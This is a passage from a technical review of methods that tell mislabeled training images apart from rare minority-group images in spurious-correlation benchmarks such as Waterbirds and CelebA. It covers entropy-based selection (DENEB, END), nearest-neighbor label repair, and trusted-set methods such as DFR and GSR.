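Another option is to train a separate model for each group to find label errors, as Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) did in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*. On artificial data in which the smaller group made up 30% of the examples, this method found more of that group's errors than a single model did, with fewer false alarms. It requires group annotations, and they tested it on artificial data and hate speech, not on images.

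*Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) estimates a confidence interval for each image's loss and selects images with a low lower bound. Images that have seldom been used in training have low lower bounds, so they are more likely to be selected. If an image's loss then falls, the image was probably rare rather than mislabeled. This uncertainty estimate still depends on the given label because the loss is calculated from it.

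### Filtering before or after debiasing

Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, counted the images that several noise filters remove. Their version of Colored MNIST has ten digit classes, each with its own color. In one setting, almost 5,000 majority images had wrong labels. Nearly every filter removed almost all of them, but also removed many of the minority images.

The filters often made the final classifier worse. With 1% minority images and 10% noise, ordinary training reached 39.2% accuracy on test images in which color no longer predicts the digit. DivideMix, which splits the images into low-loss and high-loss clusters and ignores the labels in the high-loss cluster, reached 20.5%. Co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss images for each other, reached 41.9%.

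In a second test, Ahn and Yun multiplied the loss of every minority image by 50 during training. The network then fitted these images early, so their loss fell and the filters kept them while still removing the wrong labels. On real data, this requires knowing which images belong to the minority groups. The result suggests that debiasing should come before filtering, provided that the debiasing step doesn't also emphasize the wrong labels, as it does when it selects images that the model misclassifies.

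### Why uncertainty can separate them

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a model assigns probability p(c) to class c, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over all classes.

It is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely.

Suppose a model uses both the bird and the background. The background shifts the log-odds by 3 towards the class it suggests, and the bird shifts them by 2. For a landbird in a forest the two add up to 5, and for a waterbird in a forest they partly cancel, leaving 1 in favor of "landbird". The loss and entropy are then:

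| Image | Given label | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird in a forest | landbird | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Landbird in a forest | waterbird (wrong) | 5.01 | 0.04 |
| Waterbird in a forest | waterbird | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| Waterbird in a forest | landbird (wrong) | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Ranking by loss puts the mislabeled landbird first, while ranking by entropy puts both waterbirds first, whatever their labels. At 10% noise, a perfect selection of the 240 minority images would contain 24 wrong labels (10%), compared with 68% in the error set of a background classifier. Copying the selected images many times would be safe, because nine out of ten copies would have the right label.

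The example depends on the model using both features. A model that used only the background would have an entropy of 0.19 for every bird in a forest, so selecting by entropy couldn't pick out the waterbirds. Selection by entropy therefore needs a model that has learned something about the core feature, whereas selection by errors works best, at least with clean labels, when the first model relies entirely on the shortcut.

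### How DENEB works

DENEB, Ahn and Yun's method, has three steps.

1. Train a first model on images that are probably common and correctly labeled. After a warm-up of 5 or 10 passes through all the data, DENEB fits a mixture of two bell curves to the images' losses at the start of each pass. It continues training only on images that belong to the low-loss curve with a probability above a threshold.
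2. Compute the entropy of the first model's prediction for every training image. The probability of drawing an image in the next step is its entropy divided by the sum of all entropies.
3. Train a new model on batches drawn with these probabilities, using any method for noisy labels. Ahn and Yun chose generalized cross-entropy, the robust loss mentioned earlier, because it worked best.

Low-loss filtering does a lot of harm on its own, but it is useful in DENEB's first step. The first model can be trained without the minority images, and leaving out the mislabeled ones keeps it from memorizing their wrong labels. Its predictions for mislabeled majority images therefore have low entropy, as they do for other majority images. The final model can still be trained on all the images.

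Ahn and Yun compared DENEB with four debiasing methods and seven methods for noisy labels, though not all of them on every data set. Besides Colored MNIST, they used Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each class has its own type of image corruption, such as fog or pixelation. They also used two sets of photographs: BAR, where the task is to recognize an action and the shortcut is the place, and BFFHQ, where the task is to recognize gender and the shortcut is age. The table gives accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation:

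| Data set | Stated noise rate | Labels actually wrong | Ordinary training | Best other method | DENEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1% minority images | 10% | 9% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| Colored MNIST, 5% minority images | 50% | 45% | 70.1% | 77.2% | 94.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% minority images | 10% | 9% | 25.4% | 25.1% | 26.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% minority images | 50% | 45% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 35.3% |
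| BAR | 10% | 8% | 54.4% | 56.4% | 62.3% |
| BFFHQ | 10% | 5% | 71.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% |

The actual noise rates are lower than the stated rates because Ahn and Yun replaced labels with random ones, which are sometimes correct. With only two classes, as in BFFHQ, half of the random labels match the originals.

The gains are very large on Colored MNIST and between three and six points on the photographs. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% minority images, the difference from ordinary training is within the variation between runs. The temperature setting may partly explain this. On that data set, DENEB divided the model's logits by a temperature of 10 before computing the entropy, which flattens the predictions. An image whose top class leads all others by 10 logits would have an entropy below 0.01 without the division and 2.23 with it, close to the maximum of 2.30. DENEB was therefore probably drawing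 images almost uniformly, with selection by uncertainty contributing little.

The table doesn't show how DENEB's accuracy changes with noise alone, because the share of minority images rises with the noise rate. Average accuracy on such test data can also be high while accuracy on one group is low. However, Ahn and Yun tuned every method on a held-out tenth of the training data, which had the same shortcut and noise. DENEB's results therefore don't depend on group annotations or checked labels, which most rival methods need for tuning. On Colored MNIST, DENEB took about 15 minutes to train, compared with 6 for ordinary training.

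### END's theorem

END (entropy-based debiasing), the method of Oh and colleagues, also selects by entropy and comes with a theorem. The theorem assumes that the true class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that an example x consists of d features that are each +1 or −1. Feature i equals +1 with probability p(i) in the positive class and q(i) in the negative class, independently of the other features. The given label is wrong with probability η < 1/2. A linear model minimizes the average squared error on the given labels over the whole distribution.

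Oh and colleagues score each example by how strongly its features point to its true class. For a positive example, the score is

Ψ(x) = Σ s(i) x(i),

where s(i) is positive if feature i is more common in the positive class and negative if it is more common in the other. The signs are reversed for a negative example. A low score means that an unusual number of features point to the wrong class, as the background does for a waterbird in a forest. Let R(x, z) be the share of examples of the same true class that score no higher than x, and F(H(x)) the share of all examples whose entropy is no higher than that of x. The theorem states that

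P[ R(x, z) ≤ ε | F(H(x)) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε

for any ε between 0 and 1/2, if δ is small enough and there are enough features. Every p(i) and q(i) must lie between ε and 1 − ε, and the two must differ by at least ε. With ε = 0.1, for instance, at least 90% of the most uncertain examples are among the lowest-scoring tenth of their true class.

Noise doesn't affect the selection, for a simple reason. The optimal weight of feature i is

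β(i) = k(1 − 2η)(p(i) − q(i)) / v(i),

where v(i) is the average variance of the feature within the two classes and k does not depend on the noise. Wrong labels therefore shrink all the weights, including the constant term, by the same factor. The entropy falls as the model's score moves away from zero in either direction, so multiplying every score by 1 − 2η leaves the ranking unchanged. The model selects the same examples at 30% noise as with clean labels.

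Oh and colleagues conclude that the share of wrong labels in the selected set is no greater than η. On average it is exactly η, because the selection depends only on the features and the label flips are independent of them. Their companion theorem for high-loss selection, described in the previous section, gives a share of up to 100%.

But the theorem doesn't distinguish shortcut features from core features. The score adds up every feature correlated with the class, so a landbird that looks like a duck can score as low as a normal landbird on a lake. The theorem guarantees that the selected examples are atypical, but they may not belong to a minority group. It also assumes that features are independent within each class, whereas a photograph's background changes many features at once. And it applies to a linear model with unlimited data, which can't memorize individual labels, while memorization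 is the main difficulty with neural networks.

### END's two training runs

Oh and colleagues designed END's first model to avoid two failures. If the network memorizes wrong labels, the mislabeled images can become uncertain. If it is overconfident about minority images, their entropy is too low for selection. END has three countermeasures:

- **Mean absolute error.** This loss equals 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the given label. In a two-class problem it pulls on the log-odds with strength 2p(1 − p), compared with 1 − p for the usual loss. When the model gives a wrong label a probability of 5%, the pull is therefore 0.095 instead of 0.95, and the model has little incentive to fit that label.
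- **A penalty on confident predictions.** The robust loss also pulls weakly on minority images that the model misclassifies, so the model may stay confidently wrong about them. END subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss to counteract this. The multiple is 0.3 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on CelebA.
- **A Bayesian network.** END adds random noise to each training update, so that the parameters keep moving among plausible solutions. It saves the network at regular intervals and averages the predictions of the saved versions. Where the versions disagree, the average is less certain.

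END then fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the entropies of all training images. It selects the images whose entropy exceeds a chosen cut-off in the curve's upper tail. It adds 100 copies of each selected image to the training data on Waterbirds, and 50 on CelebA. The second model trains on the enlarged data in the ordinary way, without the robust loss or the penalty.

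### Results and ablations

Oh and colleagues tested END in the same experiment as JTT and LfF. The table also includes SSA, a method from 2022 that uses group-annotated validation images to infer the groups of the training images and then applies group DRO. All figures are percentages:

| Noise rate | Waterbirds, END worst group | END average | SSA worst group | CelebA, END worst group | END average | SSA worst group |
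|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.8 | 93.4 | 88.7 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 84.2 | 91.4 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 89.3 | 73.5 |
| 20% | 83.2 | 88.7 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 90.1 | 67.4 |
| 30% | 81.8 | 85.4 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 89.2 | 63.2 |

When label noise rises from zero to 30%, END's worst-group accuracy falls by only one point on Waterbirds and by about five points on CelebA. JTT, which also copies selected images many times, collapses under the same noise. END's average accuracy on Waterbirds falls by eight points, so most of the damage there is outside the worst group.

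With clean labels, END is six to seven points behind SSA, and SSA is still ahead on Waterbirds at 10% noise. Jo and colleagues criticize END for its results on clean data and for needing two full training runs. The second objection applies equally to JTT. On Waterbirds, END's first model trains for 50 passes and its second for up to 300, so the first run is the smaller part of the training. END also needs a validation set with group annotations, because Oh and colleagues selected the models by worst-group validation accuracy.

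On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, minority images made up as much as 30% of the images END selected, six times their share of the training data. Most of the selected images were still majority images. These do little harm if about 70% of them are labeled correctly, the same share as in the full training set.

For the ablations, Oh and colleagues removed parts of the first model and repeated the experiment at 30% noise. Worst-group accuracy was:

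| First model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81.8% | 77.8% |
| Without the confidence penalty | 57.0% | 75.7% |
| Without the robust loss | 45.9% | 61.8% |
| Without either | 71.6% | 61.1% |

Even the version without either part is far ahead of JTT, so choosing images by entropy instead of by errors accounts for most of the improvement. On Waterbirds, END does worse with only one part than with neither, and worse than ordinary training, which reaches 62.9%. On CelebA, nearly all of the remaining improvement comes from the robust loss. The two parts seem to need careful balancing, which fits the 300-fold difference between the penalty's weights on the two data sets. No version omits the Bayesian averaging, so its contribution is unknown.

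Oh and colleagues also tested END on naturally noisy measurements, though not on images, in a task that predicts how strongly drugs bind to proteins. On one of their two data sets, copying the examples with the highest loss raised the worst group's mean squared error from 0.86 under ordinary training to 1.20, while END lowered it to 0.79. END's gain is smaller than the variation between runs, but the increase to 1.20 is some evidence that high-loss selection also fails with real measurement errors.

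### Memorized labels leak into the uncertainty

A network's prediction for a training image doesn't take the image's label as input, but the network may have trained on that label. Suppose it first learns that a picture shows a landbird and then begins to memorize the wrong label, "waterbird". As its prediction shifts from landbird to waterbird, it passes through 50%, where entropy is highest. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use a robust loss because of it.

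Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, show that the effect is strong enough to detect wrong labels. They trained networks on medical images with added label noise and found that entropy fell steadily for correctly labeled images but stayed high for mislabeled ones. They then flagged wrong labels using the entropy summed over all 150 passes through the data. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine the share of wrong labels found with the share of flags that are right. The second column gives the score from flagging every image.

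| Noise rate | Flagging everything | Skin images, entropy | Skin images, signed entropy | Prostate tissue, entropy | Prostate tissue, signed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 35% | 48% | 52% | 73% |
| 30% | 46% | 50% | 67% | 64% | 82% |
| 50% | 67% | 64% | 80% | 66% | 82% |

In this experiment, every class had the same noise rate, and the wrong labels depended only on an image's class. If they had not affected the network, its entropy would be no higher for mislabeled images than for the others. At 10% noise, entropy clearly helps find mislabeled images, so the labels must have influenced it. The theorem's central assumption therefore fails for networks trained this way.

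END could lose its advantage by selecting even a small share of the mislabeled images. If it selected 2% of the correctly labeled majority images in Waterbirds at 30% noise, and 6% of the mislabeled ones, adding 100 copies of each selected image would give the wrong labels in the majority groups as much total weight as the correct ones. END's results suggest that its first model kept the share of mislabeled images below this level, but a network that had memorized more of its training data might not.

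Li, Zheng and colleagues show a correctly labeled but difficult image whose entropy over time is nearly indistinguishable from that of a mislabeled one. To fix this, they count entropy as positive when the prediction matches the given label and negative when it doesn't. Mislabeled images then end up with strongly negative totals, and the table shows a clear improvement.

When the data contain a shortcut, the sign may again fail to separate rare images from mislabeled ones. If a network relies on the background, its prediction for a waterbird in a forest conflicts with the correct label, and the image looks mislabeled. The image's total recovers only if the network later learns to classify it correctly or memorizes it. Li, Zheng and colleagues tested their method on medical images and on CIFAR-100 with human label errors, but not on a shortcut benchmark, so how often this happens is unknown.

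### Signals from the course of training

Other recent methods look at how predictions change during training instead of how uncertain they are. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines high-loss images in Wei and colleagues' deliberately hard version of CIFAR-10, where 40% of the labels are wrong. For difficult but correctly labeled dogs, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class, while for cats mislabeled as dogs, the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster. The method tracks the gap between the given label's probability and that of each other class, and accepts the label if a statistical test finds an upward trend in every gap.

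The trend exists because correctly labeled images of a class resemble one another, so training on some of them also improves predictions for the rest. When a model relies on a shortcut, the same effect can worsen predictions for minority images. Early in training on Waterbirds, thousands of images of landbirds in forests raise the predicted probability of "landbird" for every forest scene, including those with waterbirds. The gap for a correctly labeled waterbird in a forest then shrinks, just as it would for a mislabeled landbird. The test might still work later in training if the network starts to use the bird itself to classify images before it memorizes the exceptions.

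*ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts images into three sets instead of two. For each of two altered versions of an image, the method keeps four running averages of the network's predictions, ordered from early to recent training. If the loss doesn't fall from each average to the next, the method treats the label as wrong and trains without it. If the loss falls and the predicted classes for the two versions always agree, it treats the label as correct. Images with falling loss but conflicting predictions form a boundary set, on which the network trains with a robust loss.

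Minority images would plausibly end up in the boundary set, whereas a two-way filter would delete them. But the loss also falls when a network memorizes a wrong label, so the set could fill up with mislabeled images if training goes on too long.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurs each training image after the network has fitted the training data to see whether the predicted class changes. A memorized image should be more fragile than one the network classifies by a general rule. On Waterbirds with its original labels, the blur changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then retrained the network with equal weight for fragile and stable images within each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups.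 The method needs no group annotations, but the results come from a single run on one data set.

Of the 462 images that Kumar's test flagged, only 169 belonged to a minority group. He argues that this matters little because giving extra weight to an ordinary majority image does hardly any harm. That is reasonable when the labels are right, but with label noise, the network would also have to memorize the mislabeled majority images, so blur should change its predictions on them just as easily as on minority images. If the blur changed 70% of those predictions too, the test would also flag about 320 mislabeled majority images at 10% noise, almost twice the number of minority images it flagged. Kumar did not add label noise, so this remains a prediction.

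## Can wrong labels be repaired from similar images before retraining?

If images that look alike usually belong to the same class, the labels of an image's neighbors can reveal that its own label is wrong. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues use this idea to repair labels before last-layer retraining in *Enhancing Robustness of Last Layer Two-Stage Fair Model Corrections* (2024), the published version of their study of label noise. They have each image's k nearest neighbors vote on its label, then run RAD or SELF, which emphasize misclassified images, on the repaired labels. They call these combinations kNN-RAD and kNN-SELF.

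On Waterbirds, the repair works well if the network learned from clean labels. With 30% of the retraining labels wrong, kNN-RAD reaches 86.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 19.5% for RAD alone. When Jo and colleagues ran kNN-RAD in 2026 with noise in the whole training pipeline, it reached only 68.9%.

### How the vote works

Label spreading, as Stromberg and colleagues call the repair, leaves the network unchanged and therefore costs little computation. It has these steps:

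1. Run each retraining image through the trained network and record its features, the 2,048 numbers that the last layer receives.
2. Find the k images with the most similar features.
3. Give the image the label that most of these neighbors have.
4. If useful, repeat the vote with the repaired labels.

Suppose that all k neighbors share the image's true class, and that noise has flipped each of their labels independently with probability η. For odd k, the vote is wrong if more than half of the neighbors have flipped labels. The probability of this is

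Σ C(k, j) η^j (1 − η)^(k − j), summed over all j above k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k neighbors. With five neighbors and 30% noise, the chance is 13.2% for three flipped labels, 2.8% for four and 0.2% for five, or 16.3% in total. Larger neighborhoods do much better:

| Noise rate | Wrong votes, k = 5 | Wrong votes, k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | under 0.001% |
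| 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 1.7% |

In theory, this reduces the noise enough for RAD to work. Using five neighbors lowers 30% noise to just below 17%, the limit for RAD's lowest weight on Waterbirds. Using 25 neighbors lowers it enough even for the highest weight.

SELF needs cleaner labels because it retrains only on the error set. At 30% noise, a vote among 25 neighbors would cut the mislabeled share of that set from 79% to about 14%. This estimate assumes that the network recognizes the bird in 90% of the images and that the remaining wrong labels are spread evenly over the images.

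### How many neighbors to use

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of independent random values, gives a simple upper bound on the share of wrong votes:

P(wrong vote) ≤ exp(−2k(1/2 − η)²).

To guarantee at most 1% wrong votes, the number of neighbors k must be at least 15 at 10% noise, 26 at 20%, 58 at 30% and 231 at 40%. The required k quadruples each time the distance between the noise rate and 50% halves. The bound is conservative, since for 25 neighbors at 30% noise it allows 13.5% wrong votes, while the exact figure is 1.7%.

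The bound covers only the randomness of the label flips and assumes that every neighbor truly belongs to the same class as the image. A larger neighborhood includes less similar images, and eventually images from other classes. The best k therefore increases with the noise, up to a limit that depends on the size of the clusters in the data.

The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, according to Jo and colleagues, so the half that Stromberg and colleagues use for retraining has about 67. If these birds form a separate cluster, they can't be a majority in a neighborhood of more than about 130 images. This limit is higher if their features are close to those of waterbirds on water.

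Stromberg and colleagues measured how many labels the vote gets right at 20% noise. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy was high with many neighbors. On Colored MNIST, it fell as the number of neighbors grew, and it depended more on the number of rounds. Colored MNIST's features form a hierarchy of less clearly separated clusters. One plausible reason is that each class combines five digits, some of which resemble a digit in the other class, such as 4 and 9.

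### How a minority image loses a correct label

A waterbird in a forest may have features closer to those of landbirds in forests than to those of other waterbirds. If a share s of its neighbors are waterbirds and the rest are landbirds, a neighbor has the label "waterbird" with probability

s(1 − η) + (1 − s)η.

For any noise rate below 50%, this exceeds one half only if s does. The image's own label doesn't help it, because the vote replaces that label. With 25 neighbors, the chance that a waterbird in a forest ends up with the label "landbird" is:

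| Waterbirds among the 25 neighbors | Clean labels | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 2% |
| 15 | 0% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 67% |
| 0 | 100% | 98% |

So the vote can replace correct labels with wrong ones even in data without label noise. The images most at risk are also the ones that RAD and SELF need. A network that misclassifies a waterbird in a forest has usually placed it among landbirds, so its neighbors tend to vote for the same wrong label. Once the image is labeled "landbird", the network's prediction counts as correct and the image drops out of the error set.

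Repeating the vote has a similar drawback. At 30% noise, the first round leaves 16% of labels wrong. If errors stayed independent, a second round with five neighbors would cut that to about 3%. But if a small group of waterbirds loses some of its correct labels in the first round, the rest are more likely to be outvoted in the second.

On Waterbirds, this harm seems to be small. With clean labels, worst-group accuracy is 90.9% for kNN-RAD and 91.2% for RAD without the vote. One reason is that the retraining data contain 3.5 landbirds on land for each waterbird on land, compared with 62 in the training set. The comparison may also understate the harm, because Stromberg and colleagues tuned k and could choose a small value for clean labels.

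CelebA should be harder because its validation set has 8,276 non-blond men and 182 blond men, a ratio of 45 to 1. The vote can work there only if the features separate blond from non-blond men fairly cleanly. The vote is also unreliable on any data set where label errors concentrate in the minority groups, because a mislabeled image's neighbors are then often mislabeled too.

### Results when the network learned from clean labels

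At 30% noise on Waterbirds, kNN-RAD scores four points lower than it does with clean labels, while RAD alone scores 72 points lower. kNN-RAD also beats last-layer retraining that uses clean background annotations, by two points when the retraining uses upweighting and by nine when it uses downsampling. At this noise rate, repairing the class labels therefore helped more than knowing every image's background. SELF, which had fallen below 1% on its own, also recovered with the nearest-neighbor vote.

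On CelebA, RAD drops to zero at 20% noise, while kNN-RAD does best at high noise rates among the methods that don't use group annotations. Colored MNIST is a weak test of the repair because RAD and SELF stay near 90% at 30% noise without it. kNN-RAD and kNN-SELF are also robust on that dataset.

Stromberg and colleagues also tried spreading the group annotations instead of the class labels. Repairing the annotations would be useful because their work on RAD had shown that wrong annotations damage the methods that depend on them. But the vote worked less well on annotations than on class labels. The network learned to separate classes, so images with the same background or gender probably form looser clusters than images of the same class.

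### Noise in the whole pipeline

All these results use features from a network trained only on correct labels. In practice, someone with noisy retraining labels usually has noisy training labels too. Stromberg and colleagues also tested features from a network trained on noisy labels, and the vote still improved RAD and SELF considerably on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

Jo and colleagues then compared kNN-RAD with other methods under noise in the training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with Group DRO and END for comparison:

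| | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, kNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| CelebA, kNN-RAD | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| CelebA, Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| CelebA, END | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

On Waterbirds, kNN-RAD now loses 22 points rather than four between clean labels and 30% noise. It remains far ahead of Group DRO, so the repair still helps, but it falls behind END at high noise on both data sets. Stromberg and colleagues had found kNN-RAD ahead of END on CelebA, but they compared kNN-RAD on clean features with figures from END's original publication, where noise affected all the training data. Jo and colleagues also copied END's figures, so there is still no comparison of the two methods in one experiment.

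### What else could explain the gap

With clean labels, the two studies' kNN-RAD results on Waterbirds are within 0.1 points of each other, so Jo and colleagues probably reproduced the method faithfully. The 18-point gap at 30% noise is too large to be chance, since their three runs vary by about two points. Damaged features may not explain the whole gap, because the set-ups may differ in other ways.

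One possible difference is the choice of images for the vote. Stromberg and colleagues use images that the network has not trained on. Jo and colleagues flip labels in the training set and don't state which images they retrained the last layer on. If they used the training images, the vote has two extra problems. Minority images are much rarer among the neighbors, and the network may have memorized wrong labels. When a network memorizes the label "waterbird" for a landbird, it moves that image's features towards those of waterbirds, so the neighbors are mostly waterbirds and the vote keeps the wrong label.

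If moderate memorization raised the chance that a neighbor votes for the wrong class from 30% to 45%, a vote among 25 neighbors would be wrong 31% of the time instead of 2%. That error rate is well above the 17% at which RAD's smallest weight fails.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) finds that retraining the last layer works significantly better on held-out data than on training data, even without label noise. This is another reason to expect worse results from training images. However, kNN-RAD reached 91.0% with clean labels in Jo and colleagues' experiment, which shows no sign of this disadvantage.

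Tuning is another possible cause. Jo and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, and a range of neighborhood sizes and weights that suits clean features may not suit noisy ones. The two studies also differ in more than the noise in the network. At 20% noise on Waterbirds, SELF reached 14.7% in Jo and colleagues' experiment and 1.4% in Stromberg and colleagues', although the additional noise in the network should have made the first result worse. SELF failed in both, but a noise rate in one study is not equivalent to the same rate in the other.

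The gap therefore shows that kNN-RAD is no longer nearly immune to noise when the whole pipeline is noisy. It is less certain how much of the loss comes from the features themselves.

### How well features survive noisy training

Experiments outside the shortcut benchmarks suggest that wrong labels mainly damage the layers near the output. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports an extreme test in which networks were trained on completely random labels with data augmentation. Each network had an encoder, which produces the features, followed by a projector made of a few more layers. A nearest-neighbor vote on the encoder's features recovered the true classes better than the same vote in the untrained network, but it couldn't recover the random labels. In the projector, the true classes became harder to recover and the random labels became easier to recover.

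This is encouraging for label spreading, which uses features from below the last layer. But the classifiers used on Waterbirds have only a single linear layer above their features instead of a projector, so they have less capacity to memorize wrong labels without changing the features.

The choice of layer also affects the vote. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) compares several layers on CIFAR-10 and finds that using the last convolutional layer recovers the most labels. Shallower layers don't separate the classes, and the layer next to the output is probably too strongly influenced by the noisy labels. On Clothing1M, which has real labeling errors, a method based on such votes reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training.

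In *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019), linear classifiers trained for a new task on a network's features tended to do better when the network had been trained with less label noise. At 80% uniform noise, far above the 30% in the Waterbirds experiments, the features got worse in all four blocks of the network.

Features can also change before the network has fitted many wrong labels. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) looked for loops in the arrangement of CIFAR-10 images in feature space and measured the range of distances over which each loop persists. After 10 passes through the data, correctly labeled and mislabeled images looked the same by this measure. After 50 passes, loops were more persistent among the mislabeled images, although the network predicted the assigned wrong label for only 7%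 to 11% of them. This measurement doesn't show whether such loops change which images are nearest neighbors.

Wrong labels can still do harm in retraining even when the features are good. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) describes classifiers trained on a network's intermediate features, which resist noise to some degree. Treating images with suspect labels as unlabeled raised accuracy on new domains from 83.2% to 85.2%. The gain is modest, but the network had already been chosen for its validation performance.

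One way to avoid the problem is to use neighbors earlier, before the network has memorized many of the noisy labels. *Learning With Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels* (Iscen, 2022) uses the similarity between images to correct the training signal during training. Another way is to take the features from a model that was not trained on the noisy labels. *Robust Classification under Noisy Labels* (Bozkurt and Ortega, 2025) reports that simple neighbor votes on the features of foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, can work well even under severe label noise.

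Pretrained features avoid contamination from the wrong labels, but voting among similar images can still mislabel minority images. A general-purpose network isn't trained to give the bird more weight than the forest behind it. If its features place a photo of a waterbird in a forest near other forest photos, most of which show landbirds, the vote will change the correct label to "landbird".

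## What can a small set of trusted labels do?

Uncertainty scores and neighbor votes are meant to identify wrong labels from the noisy data alone. An alternative is to use a trusted set, a small set of images whose class labels have been checked by hand, often with group annotations as well. Most of the methods described so far already need a trusted set, but only to choose settings such as the learning rate. Three other methods use it in training. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) trains the last layer on it. Group-robust Sample Reweighting (GSR) uses it to measure which noisy training images help the worst group. POTER gives a training image more weight the better it matches a reference drawn from the trusted set.

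On Waterbirds, all three use the validation set, which is smaller than the training set but much better balanced:

| | Training set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 |

The validation set has 599 correctly labeled minority images, while the training set has only 240 even without added noise. A method could therefore do well under label noise just because it uses the validation set, so it matters how much the noisy training images improve its performance.

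### DFR: refitting the last layer

DFR was the subject of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. It has these steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the features fixed.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset of the trusted set, with all images from the smallest group and equally many from each other group. On Waterbirds, this gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
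4. Fit a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.
5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights.

The penalty matters because the last layer has 2,048 inputs, enough to memorize 532 labels. With clean training labels, DFR reaches 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the penalty and 87.7% without it. On CelebA, DFR with the penalty reaches 88.3%.

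DFR works because ordinary training usually teaches a network the core feature but gives that feature too little weight in the last layer. One network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test images. When a plain gray background replaced the scenery, it recognized at least 93.7% of the birds in each class. A network trained without any minority images did about as well on gray backgrounds, although its worst-group accuracy on normal images was only 38.4%.

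Wrong training labels can affect DFR only through the features, but wrong labels in the trusted set harm it more directly because the new last layer learns from them. In Stromberg and colleagues' experiment with downsampling, a procedure close to DFR, making 30% of the retraining labels wrong lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14 points.

### GSR: weighting images by their influence

DFR does not use the training labels once it has the features. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, instead train the last layer on ordinary training images and use the trusted set only to decide how much weight each image gets.

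Their method needs to know how the loss on the trusted set would change if one training image counted slightly more. Let ψ be the weights of the last layer, ℓ(i) the loss on training image i, and L(g) the average loss on the trusted images of group g. The influence of image i on group g is

I(i, g) = −∇L(g)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to ψ and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. The formula has two parts. If the weight of image i rises slightly, the best-fitting ψ moves by −H⁻¹∇ℓ(i) per unit of added weight. Multiplying this shift by ∇L(g) gives the change in the group's loss. A negative influence means that the image helps the group.

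H would be far too large to compute for a whole network, but retraining only the last layer makes the calculation feasible. It also makes the calculation exact, because a linear layer with a penalty on the squared weights has a single best solution.

The sign of the influence depends on the label. Suppose the current last layer gives a waterbird in a forest a 30% probability of being a waterbird. With the correct label, extra weight on this image raises the waterbird score of similar images, including the trusted waterbirds on land, so their loss falls. With the wrong label "landbird", extra weight lowers that score and their loss rises. (This ignores H, which adjusts for how firmly the other training images already fix each direction of ψ.)

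The training loop is as follows:

1. Set aside a random 10% of the training set and train the network on the other 90%. On Waterbirds, the held-out part has 479 images.
2. Split the trusted set in half. One half, the target set, guides the weights, and the other half selects the final model.
3. Give all held-out images equal weight.
4. Refit the last layer on the weighted held-out images.
5. Measure the loss of each group in the target set, and raise the importance of groups with high loss, much as Group DRO does.
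6. Add up each image's influence over the groups, using these importances. Lower the image's weight if the total is positive and raise it if the total is negative. Set negative weights to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one.
7. Return to step 4. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the loop runs 100 times, and the method keeps the last layer that does best on the second half of the trusted set.

The two halves have to be separate because the weights can overfit the target set, even though no trusted image trains the classifier directly. Without the matrix H, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds drops from 92.9% to 87.5%.

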